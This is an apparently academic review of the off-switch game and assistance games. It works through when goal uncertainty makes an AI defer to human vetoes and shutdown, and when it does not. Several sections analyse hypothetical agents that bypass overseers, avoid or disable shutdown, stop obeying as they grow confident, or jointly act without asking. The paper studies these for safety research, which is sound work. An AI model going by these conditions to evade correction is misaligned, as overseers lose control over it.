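# Implicit goal uncertainty in language models and deference in the off-switch game

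## The off-switch argument and what implicit goal uncertainty means

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that a person can turn off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. AI safety researchers have long worried that a competent machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off, because it usually cannot reach that goal once it is off. This incentive exists even if nobody programmed the machine to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that the incentive reverses if the machine is unsure what the person wants and treats the person's use of the switch as evidence about what they want.

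The argument assumes a machine that assigns probabilities to possible goals and computes its choices from them. Large language models, the neural networks behind most current AI assistants, have no component designed to do this. A language model converts text, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations, and then uses them to produce more text. The activations may still carry information about what the user might want, but it is much less clear that this information would make a model accept correction or act cautiously, or that it would let overseers check the model's guess about the user.

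### How the game works

The off-switch game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot can take an action worth $U$ to the person, where $U$ may be negative. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's payoff is whatever the person gets. The robot moves first and has three options.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would stop the action | Payoff if the person would allow it |
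|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the person | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's four authors. Alice has a software assistant, Rob, which must decide whether to book her an expensive hotel. Her message might be "Book me somewhere nice for the conference", which leaves open whether she wants to pay that much. Given what Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is then worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, Alice approves whenever the booking is worth at least zero to her. This has a 60% probability, and the average value in those cases is 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

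The extra 8 comes from the bookings Alice vetoes. In 40% of cases the hotel would have cost her 20 on average, and her refusal replaces that loss with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as $\Delta$, the expected payoff of waiting minus the better of the other two options. When the person always chooses correctly,

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}.$$

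The left-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off (18 for Rob), and the right-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of acting at once (8). Neither can be negative, and this is the main step in the proof that waiting never has a lower expected payoff than either alternative in this setting.

For uncertainty to produce this result, Rob must be able to hear from Alice, and her answer must depend on what she wants. A machine in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model defers because a veto gives it information about what the human wants. If Rob couldn't hear from Alice, Rob would book despite the spread from −40 to 60, just as a machine certain that the hotel was worth 10 would. If Alice approved 60% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob expects from booking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that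 works at random to a lightning strike.

### Assistance games and Russell's proposal

The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which a person and a robot share a payoff that only the person knows, so the robot must infer it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" decision problems and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defined the basic two-player version, which has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes, and a reward function with a hidden parameter $\theta$ that only the person observes. Both players know a prior distribution over $\theta$ and receive the same reward at every step. This shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without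 any explicit rule that they do so.

They also proved that the robot's belief about $\theta$ is a sufficient statistic: an optimal robot needs only that belief and the current state of the world, and can discard the full history of what the person did. The theorem specifies what information the robot needs, but not how the robot must represent it. A program could store the belief as a table of probabilities. A neural network would also satisfy the theorem if its activations encoded the same belief and its later layers used it correctly.

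Russell has made these models the basis of a broader proposal. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls it a mistake to build machines that optimize a fixed, known objective, because people rarely manage to specify their objectives completely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he bases his alternative on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

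Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of both game papers, has been more guarded. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction, because the Bayesian inference of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives in systems powerful enough to be a threat. Scale has been part of the difficulty. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier experiments mostly used ten or so possible reward parameters in small grid worlds, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. Language models already handle requests in open-ended language, so a belief that a model acquired in training might cover a range of objectives that hand-built inference has not.

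### Posterior, value of information, calibration and amortized inference

A posterior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible goals after seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the evidence given that goal, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the expensive hotel, and she then mentions that her employer is paying. If a traveller who wants the hotel is six times as likely to say this as one who doesn't, Rob's posterior probability that Alice wants it is 90%.

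The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. In the example above, Alice's answer is worth 8 to Rob. Neth also gives a version in which Rob is more confident. He is 90% certain that Alice wants the hotel, and its value lies anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is then worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but Alice's answer is worth only 0.5.

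This makes calibration important. An agent is calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies. If Rob is calibrated, then of every hundred requests where it is 90% confident that the person wants the expensive hotel, about ninety come from people who do. Now suppose Rob puts the value of the booking between −10 and 90 when the evidence supports only a range from −40 to 60, and suppose that interrupting Alice subtracts 1 from the value of asking (the original game has no penalty for waiting). Rob computes 39.5 for asking and 40 for booking, so it books. On the correct belief, asking was worth 17 and booking 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

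Amortized inference means training a network to map evidence directly to a belief or an action, instead of applying Bayes' rule anew each time. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) describes the standard method, which is to adjust the network's weights in advance until its output for given data is close to the true posterior. A network trained on thousands of travel requests, each paired with what the traveller turned out to want, could read Alice's message and output "60%" in a single pass. It could also go directly to a booking or a question, without ever producing an explicit probability.

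These fast answers can be unreliable. *Posterior SBC* (2025), a paper on checking such networks, notes that an amortized answer typically takes well under a second and argues that users need strong diagnostics to know how far to trust it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) compares a network's single pass to fast human intuition, which may be incoherent and may break down on inputs unlike the training data.

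### One request, two kinds of belief

A system has explicit goal uncertainty when it stores a posterior over goals as a separate object and computes its choice from that posterior. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, maintains a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every action the person takes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system of this type for ordinary language, called REVOIR, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

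A system that followed REVOIR's plan would have a language model read Alice's message and write out candidate intents, such as "wants the conference hotel whatever it costs" and "wants somewhere comfortable within the company limit". The model would then score how well each intent fits the conversation, and the system would store the results as a weighted list. Next, the system would simulate Alice's possible answers to a question, estimate how much better the booking would be after each one, and subtract a penalty for her effort in reading and replying. It would ask the question only if asking still came out better than acting now. An engineer could open the list, change a weight, and recompute the decision.

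The weights still come from a language model's judgement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose verbal scores over the model's raw text probabilities because those probabilities often shift with typos and text length. So even this explicit belief depends on an implicit one, and is only as good as the verbal scores.

Implicit goal uncertainty is information, held only in a network's activations, about how likely different goals are. It affects the output, if at all, through learned computation. A plain language model that receives Alice's message will produce either a booking command or a question. Before it does, its activations may or may not reflect that Alice is only somewhat more likely to want the expensive hotel than the cheaper one. If the model asks Alice a question, that does not show whether they do, because the model might have learned only that travel requests usually get a follow-up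 question.

To look for such a belief directly, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads a given piece of information from the activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses this method on a grid-world task with a key and a door. Its probes take the activations at three successive tokens (units of text), 8,640 numbers in all, and predict the agent's position, whether it holds the key and the status of the door. The study combines these predictions into a probability distribution over complete task states and measures how spread out that distribution is, both before the model reasons and just before it acts. An equivalent probe for Alice's request would have to return a distribution over what she wants, such as 60/40. However, a person's wishes are a different kind of thing from the state of a door, so a successful probe for the door is weak evidence that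 a probe for wishes would work.

### The three claimed benefits

Deference, in which the machine leaves the decision to the person and accepts any veto, correction or shutdown, has the firmest support. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it follows, in the off-switch game, from uncertainty about the person's preferences and the assumption that the person chooses well. Russell repeats the result and extends it, writing that such a robot will in general defer to human control actions. The proof relies on strong assumptions, and Neth questions whether real agents would meet them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the incentive to defer can fail when the person and the machine each see only part of the situation.

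The argument for conservatism, meaning avoiding irreversible or unrequested effects when the goal is unclear, is less rigorous. Russell claims that a robot solving an assistance game will "generally" act in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing features of the world whose value it does not know. He lists this among results that researchers can establish and cites a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues on preferences implicit in the state of the world, but he states no theorem. The off-switch calculation does not prove the claim either. If Alice is unreachable and the hotel gives no refunds, booking is still worth 10 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected value books the hotel despite a 40% chance that she would have objected. The agent needs something more to be cautious, such as a prior that treats the way people have left things as evidence of what they value.

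*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related safety argument that a Bayesian system that fails to represent competing explanations can make predictions that are both wrong and overconfident, raising the risk of harm. However, the posterior in this argument is over theories of the world, and the argument applies to goals only by analogy.

The remaining benefit, a posterior that overseers can inspect, is still a hope in the literature. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designing systems as solutions to assistance games could expose interfaces that are "much more controllable and understandable". In 2022 Russell expected AI to swing back toward modular representations with well-defined meanings, and counted transparency among their advantages. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) does infer an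 explicit distribution over a person's goals, but leaves "white-box, interpretable" planning of clarifying questions to future work. A stored belief is easier to inspect than an activation vector, but it is unclear whether a person could make sense of one spread over $10^{400}$ goals.

### What an implicit belief would need

For a belief in a model's activations to do the work of the explicit one, several things have to be true together.

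1. The belief exists. Alice's message must leave a trace in the activations that varies with how likely each reading is. A model that settles on one reading immediately has no uncertainty to act on.
2. It is about the person's goal. Uncertainty over which hotels have free rooms, or a general signal that "somewhere nice" is vague English, is not an estimate of what Alice wants.
3. It is calibrated, at least well enough that the gain from asking does not vanish through overconfidence.
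4. It drives the choice. A 60/40 split that a probe can recover, but that has no effect on the booking command, gives Alice no protection.
5. A correction counts as evidence. When Alice writes "stop", the probability that she wants the hotel has to fall. If the model processes her message as an obstacle to the booking or as a random interruption, the argument for deference no longer applies.
6. An overseer can read it, and what the overseer reads is the same information that drives the choice.

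An explicit design guarantees some of these. The designer writes a data structure for the belief, defines its entries to be about the user's goal, and makes it an input to the decision rule. The design doesn't guarantee calibration, and a correction counts as evidence only if the designer's model of the user treats it as such. In a trained network, all six are empirical questions, because training shapes outputs on the inputs it covers, and many different internal computations can produce the same outputs. A network can also have some of the six without the others. For example, it might wait for Alice because of a belief that nobody can read, or have a belief that a probe reads perfectly but that doesn't affect the booking.

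## The theory of deference from explicit uncertainty

If a robot stores its belief about a person's goal as an explicit posterior, we can calculate how much it gains by deferring to her. When the person never makes mistakes, the robot provably does at least as well in expectation by deferring. The calculation also gives conditions under which the robot does better to ignore her, and critics have spent most of a decade finding realistic situations that meet them.

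### Why a rational person's veto is worth waiting for

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$ to her, so that waiting is worth $E[\pi(U)U]$ on average. For any person, rational or not, the incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0).$$

A perfectly rational person allows an action exactly when it is worth at least zero to her. Waiting therefore gets the robot the better of $U$ and 0 in every case, while a robot that decides alone has to pick one option for all cases, so waiting can't do worse on average. This is the first half of Theorem 1 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The second half is that $\Delta$ is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, but it reaches zero only when the robot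 is certain.

In the hotel example, booking at once was worth 10 to Rob and waiting was worth 18. If Rob were instead sure that the hotel is worth exactly 10, the average of the original belief, booking and waiting would both be worth 10, and the gain of 8 from waiting would disappear. Replacing a belief with its average does no harm in most decision problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with no way to learn more about its reward behaves the same whether it has a spread of possible reward functions or only their mean. The replacement matters here because an informed person with an off switch gives Rob a way to learn more.

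Rob is then indifferent between booking and waiting, so any chance of a mistake by Alice makes it better to book without asking. If she wrongly vetoes one good hotel in ten, for example, waiting is worth only 9. The table compares this Rob with two others who are unsure, assuming Alice is as likely to veto a hotel she would want as to approve one she wouldn't.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Booking at once | Waiting, if Alice never errs | Waiting, if she errs one time in ten | Error rate above which booking wins |
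|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 1.2% |

Booking is the better choice on average under all three beliefs, but the highest rate of human error at which the robot still defers ranges from zero to almost a third. Neth uses the case in the last row to argue that a fairly confident robot will bypass people who are right nearly 99% of the time.

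### The threshold when people make mistakes

A fixed error rate is crude, because people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. At $\beta = 0$ she is perfectly rational, and as $\beta$ grows her choices approach coin flips. If $\beta = 10$, Alice approves a hotel worth 30 to her about 95% of the time and one worth 10 about 73% of the time. She lets through a hotel worth −20 about 12% of the time.

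They also assume that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and show that the incentive splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random. The other term is what it gains because overrides follow the person's interests, and this gain scales with the variance of the robot's belief.

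Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into an exact boundary. The robot does at least as well by deferring if and only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Beyond the boundary it acts at once if $\mu$ is positive and switches itself off if $\mu$ is negative.

The proof is short. Suppose $\mu$ is positive, so that the alternative to waiting is acting. Waiting changes the result only when Alice vetoes, which has probability $1/(1+e^{U/\beta})$, and a veto saves her $-U$. The incentive is therefore

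$$\Delta = E\!\left[\frac{-U}{1+e^{U/\beta}}\right] = -E\!\left[e^{-U/2\beta}\cdot\frac{U}{e^{U/2\beta}+e^{-U/2\beta}}\right].$$

Multiplying a normal curve by $e^{-U/2\beta}$ gives another normal curve of the same width, rescaled and moved left by $\sigma^2/2\beta$. The remaining fraction is an odd function of $U$, so its average under the moved curve has the same sign as the new centre, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. Because of the minus sign in front, $\Delta$ has the opposite sign. The case of negative $\mu$ follows by symmetry.

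Suppose Rob expects the hotel to be worth 10 to Alice, who has $\beta = 10$. If Rob's standard deviation is 20, the boundary is $400/20 = 20$, which is above 10, so Rob defers. Waiting is worth about 12.1 to it. If the standard deviation is 12, the boundary is $144/20 = 7.2$, and Rob books without asking because waiting is worth only about 9.3. Rob stops deferring when the standard deviation falls below roughly 14.1. Rob's best guess about the hotel and Alice's reliability are the same in every case.

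Making $\sigma$ too large would make a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds robots for customers with varying tastes and can choose how uncertain each robot is. The robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robots worse at picking what to propose, and the loss was steeper when they had more actions to choose from. So artificial doubt does the most harm in the open-ended settings where oversight is probably most valuable.

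### Three predictions

The threshold yields predictions that an experimenter could check on any agent without looking inside it:

1. Deference rises with uncertainty about what the person wants.
2. Deference falls as the action's expected value moves away from zero, in either direction.
3. Deference falls as the person becomes more error-prone.

Each prediction can come out right for the wrong reason. An agent that asks follow-up questions merely out of habit could satisfy the prediction about uncertainty. The prediction about expected value needs care when that value is negative, because in the model the agent then abandons the action without asking. A tester who counts only unauthorized actions would record this as good behaviour, although the person never got to decide.

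The prediction about human error is the most informative and the least comfortable. An agent trained only to obey would stop for anyone, but one that follows the off-switch argument should be harder to stop when it has reason to think the person giving the order is confused. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which they think shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent with a low opinion of its overseers' judgment would treat adults the same way.

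### Deference that fades as the agent learns

If deference rises with uncertainty, it should fall as the agent learns. For example, Rob might start with a standard deviation of 20, watch Alice travel for a year, and end up below 14.1, after which it would book without asking her.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose people tell an AI to let them shut it down because they know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. If the AI accepts this, it has an even better option. It can learn the goal by observing them and then stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to Russell's group at Berkeley. It illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite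 colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, and that uncertainty about human preferences would not make it stop.

In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her goal. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather information from them, and then decide whether to act.

Fading deference seems harmless if the agent has learned correctly, since a Rob that knows what Alice wants will override her only when she is making a mistake by her own standards. But people want an off switch mainly as insurance against an agent that has learned the wrong thing and become sure of it, and in that case learning has already removed the uncertainty that made the agent defer. The theorem still holds, but this objection limits how long its protection lasts. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason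 to defer while it still has something to learn, and people have to use that time to find out whether it is learning correctly.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show how deference fades as a robot learns a person's preferences from her orders. In each round the person orders an action, sometimes mistakenly, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. They prove that the best robot acts on its average estimate of her preferences and does at least as well, in expectation, as a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions per round, the learning robot obeyed less and less, until it obeyed only when she had ordered the best action.

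*Should Robots be Obedient?* presents this as a reason to build robots that can disobey, because a blindly obedient robot can't do better than the person commanding it. Others see the same behaviour as a flaw, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a "feature" or a "bug". Which view is right depends on how likely the robot's model of the person is to be wrong. Milli and colleagues think models of anything as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong.

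### When the belief leaves out the truth

Milli and colleagues tested two kinds of incorrect model. In one, the robot's description of the choices included irrelevant features, which made the robot more obedient than it should have been, though it still learned to outperform blind obedience. In the other, the description left out features the person cared about, which made the robot less obedient than it should have been and sometimes worse than a robot that just followed orders. For example, if Alice cares about noise but Rob's model includes only price and distance, Rob treats her veto of a cheap, central, noisy hotel as a mistake and discounts it. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

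They also propose a way for the robot to check whether its model of human preferences is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in their simulation, and records what it would have done after each order if that order had been its only evidence. They use a robot that acts on whichever preferences make the orders most probable, because such a robot should follow a first order whenever any preferences it can represent would justify it. If the recorded choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing from the model, a robot that ran this check did better than one that didn't.

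Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that such repairs do not fix the basic weakness. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 to her, with equal probability. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders.

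The disaster happens only when the bug and the bad value coincide, which is 5% of the time. At −50 each, those cases lower the average payoff by 2.5. Since the payoff is never more than 2, no strategy for the person can bring the average above zero. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to respond to it.

This robot is uncertain about the relevant variable, but Theorem 1 gives it no reason to defer because the robot assigns zero probability to going ahead being a mistake. An agent can have a wide posterior and still be impossible to correct if the same action is best under every hypothesis.

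Carey acknowledges that the theorems hold when the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors. He objects that a shutdown button exists for when they contain errors. If the robot's code forces it to obey the shutdown command, the person in his example can order the safe action and then shutdown, for an average payoff of 0.9. The improvement disappears if the robot can take a route on which the button is unavailable. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward calibrated to make it indifferent fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit.

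Carey also gives a case that defeats the initial-obedience check. A robot whose code treats two different actions as one will see its predictions of the person confirmed every time, pass the check, and then perform the wrong action. He ends by recommending a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, and he thinks a system with one could probably still fit the assistance-game framework. That recommendation looks sound, and it implies that uncertainty about goals shouldn't be the only safeguard.

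### A robot that cannot be corrected in time

In Carey's example, the robot has the wrong reward function. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that a robot can also go wrong when its list of goals is right and it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and the person knows which one she wants. Two blocks are already down, one on top of the other, and each player has one block left. The "side" shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the "mixed" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person can't speak, so she can only tell the robot which shape she wants by where she puts her block.

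Suppose she wants the side shape and places her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone building the side shape would certainly place a block there, while someone building the mixed shape could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. If $b$ is the robot's prior probability for the side shape, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

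The robot changes course only if this probability exceeds one half, which requires $b$ to be above one third. A robot that starts out more than two thirds confident in the mixed shape stays with it. With $b = 0.25$, her move raises the probability of the side shape only to 0.4, and the robot puts its block on top. If she places her own block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the mixed shape and completes it. Neither move gets her the shape she wants, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a person who never makes a mistake.

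The same paper then changes only how the robot interprets her move. The second robot assumes she knows it is watching and chooses her move partly to inform it. A person who wanted the mixed shape would place her block on top, since that leaves the robot in no doubt. So a block at the side must mean she wants the side shape. As her assumed rationality increases, the robot's belief in the side shape approaches certainty from any starting point, and the robot completes the right structure.

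Both robots had the same prior and the same two hypotheses, so the fault in the first robot was in its model of how people's behaviour relates to their goals. The remedy works this neatly only in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. It also depends on her choosing her move to inform the robot, and the paper notes that earlier work had questioned this kind of interpretation because people might not behave that way. The game also has no "stop" command. A veto would rescue her here, provided the robot counted it as strong evidence.

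### Facts the person cannot see

A perfectly rational person may still lack facts that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that the AI will then sometimes avoid shutdown even when both play as well as possible. For example, Rob might have read that the conference has moved across town, next to the expensive hotel. If Alice doesn't know this, she will veto the booking for reasons that no longer apply, and Rob will learn little from her veto about what she would want if she knew.

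Rob could tell her, and more communication never lowers their shared payoff, but the paper also finds that a limited channel can make the AI defer less than it would with none. The paper presents this as a trade-off for designers to weigh, since a change that makes the pair more successful on average can weaken the person's control.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will respect shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of these are that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. Both are strong assumptions. If Alice has seen a review that Rob hasn't, the proof no longer applies.

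### Objections to the decision theory

The objections so far accept that the robot maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Neth questions both assumptions. The off-switch theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome, and agents that follow them sometimes avoid new evidence because it might mislead them. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also turn information down. A designer might want either kind of agent because it is cautious, but would then lose the guarantee that it defers.

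Certainty about updating is also hard to justify. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system would only approximate it, and a sufficiently capable system's model of itself would presumably include this limitation. Neth argues that, given any nonzero chance of updating wrongly, refusing information is rational in some situation.

His remaining objection is about deference itself. Good's theorem covers an agent that hears the evidence and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that defers gives up the choice. For the confident Rob in the last row of the table, if Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, waiting and doing what she says is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. This Rob would be happy to ask and would then ignore the answer, so an experiment that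 only counts how often an agent asks doesn't show whether it defers.

Neth considers the reply that a robot with a sensible prior is right not to defer when errors are likely. He answers that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's prior over those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. He responds to the suggestion that failures might be rare by arguing that a single one could be irreversible and that people often make misleading statements about what they want. The argument about priors seems the more damaging of his points, since it doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory or much human error.

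### Several agents at once

Agrawal and colleagues derived their threshold to help answer a different question, whether agents that defer when alone still defer in a group. In their example, two AI agents each run one advertising campaign, and a human marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager has $\beta = 1$, so the threshold is 0.5, and each agent, if it were alone, would slightly prefer waiting (worth 0.49) to acting (worth 0.48).

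If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint value is 40% of one plus 60% of the other. Suppose the second agent launches without asking. The first then expects −0.10 if it launches too and −0.18 if it waits, because waiting lets the manager run only the second agent's campaign, which the first agent thinks is bad. So the first agent launches, and the second has the same reason to launch. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomizes is that both bypass the manager.

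When the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer alone also defer together, and this holds for any number of agents. The result is fragile because a bonus for acting together can break it. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action is within the threshold for deferring, but a bonus of 0.15 raises the effective value to 0.55, and the agent no longer defers. The model assumes that agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. The paper suggests that communication might help them settle on deferring, but warns that it would need careful design to prevent agents from misrepresenting themselves.

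### Which limits an implicit belief shares

Most of these limits come from the content of the belief and the person's reliability, so they apply however the agent stores the belief. If a network's activations encoded Rob's belief and its later layers used that belief in the same way, the network would stop deferring at the same standard deviation of about 14.1. The same problems would also arise if its hypotheses omitted a goal, if some information were available only to the network, or if a second agent acted first. The problem from the block-building game would apply too. A language model has learned from its training data how people's words relate to their wishes, and if it treats "stop" as weak evidence, a lopsided prior will outweigh that evidence.

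Deference could fade sooner when uncertainty is implicit. A system with explicit uncertainty starts from a prior that someone chose and narrows it at a rate anyone can follow. A trained network may settle on one interpretation of a request from its first few words. It would then have as little reason to defer as a fully updated agent, without having learned anything about this particular user.

Explicit models and networks differ more in how they can be repaired. The separate shutdown module that Carey recommends suits both, because it doesn't rely on the belief. The initial-obedience check of Milli and colleagues could in principle run on a network, since it only compares the agent's choices with the orders it received. But they can interpret a mismatch because they have proved how their robot treats a first order, and nobody has such a proof for a language model. A missing feature can be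 added to an explicit model by editing it, whereas a network would need new training, with no assurance that the feature would end up in the belief.

Neth's doubts about exact updating weaken the guarantee for both kinds of system. Neth also remarks that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility. An explicit system computes $\Delta$, whereas for a language model $\Delta$ is a hypothesis about how the model will behave, which the three predictions can test.

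One result appears to rule out implicit beliefs. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study a version of the off-switch game in which the robot learns the person's utilities from the preferences she reports. They had introduced this setting in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). They prove that if the person is boundedly rational, the robot must explicitly model its uncertainty about her utilities to remain under her supervision. They conclude that designers have to abandon the deterministic predictions that standard neural networks produce.

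However, they use "deterministic" to mean point predictions, which are single best estimates with no spread. Their proof excludes the Rob who replaced a range from −40 to 60 with the number 10. A network that carried the whole range in its activations, and whose choices depended on how wide it was, would not be making a point prediction in this sense, even if nobody had written the range down.

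## The theory of beliefs learned in training but never written down

A network can learn to represent a spread of possible goals in its activations because doing so helps it predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, engineers adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token of existing text as well as possible. The people who wrote that text had goals they didn't write down, and a network predicts the text better if it tracks those goals. Ortega, Wang and colleagues made this precise in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) by working out what the best possible predictor does.

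### Why good prediction needs a belief about the goal

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 travel requests, each followed by the hotel the traveller chose. In 600 requests the traveller chose the expensive hotel, and 180 of these mentioned that an employer was paying. In the other 400 the traveller chose the cheap hotel, and 20 of these mentioned an employer paying. Training penalizes the network with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next.

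Among the 200 travellers who mentioned an employer, 180 chose the expensive hotel. A network that gives this choice probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$ on their requests. The loss is 0.55 at $q = 0.6$, 0.33 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.47 at $q = 0.99$, and it is lowest at exactly $q = 0.9$. Rob got the same 90% from Bayes' rule, using a prior of 60% and a clue six times as likely under one goal as the other. The network doesn't need either of those numbers, because it only has to learn that 0.9 is the best output for messages like these.

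The general argument is short. Let $P(\theta)$ be how often goal $\theta$ occurs in the training data, and $P(\tau\mid\theta)$ the probability that someone with that goal produces the text $\tau$. The loss depends only on the text, so a network that gives text $\tau$ the probability $\pi(\tau)$ has an expected loss of

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

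This sum is smallest when $\pi = P$. The best predictor is therefore a Bayesian mixture, an average over goals weighted by their prior probabilities. Conditioning the mixture on the text so far, $x_{<t}$, gives its prediction for the next token:

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

The weights are now posterior probabilities, although no one gave the network a prior, a likelihood or an instruction to apply Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues call the update amortized.

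The prior comes from the training data. If people on expense accounts wrote more than their share of the travel requests, the network will overestimate how often users want the expensive hotel, and its probabilities will be calibrated for the data but not for Alice. Rare goals also take longer to recognize. Over a whole conversation, the mixture's total log loss is at most $-\ln P(\theta)$ higher than that of a predictor told the goal in advance. This bound is about 0.5 nats for a goal with a prior of 60%, but almost 14 nats for a goal held by one writer in a million.

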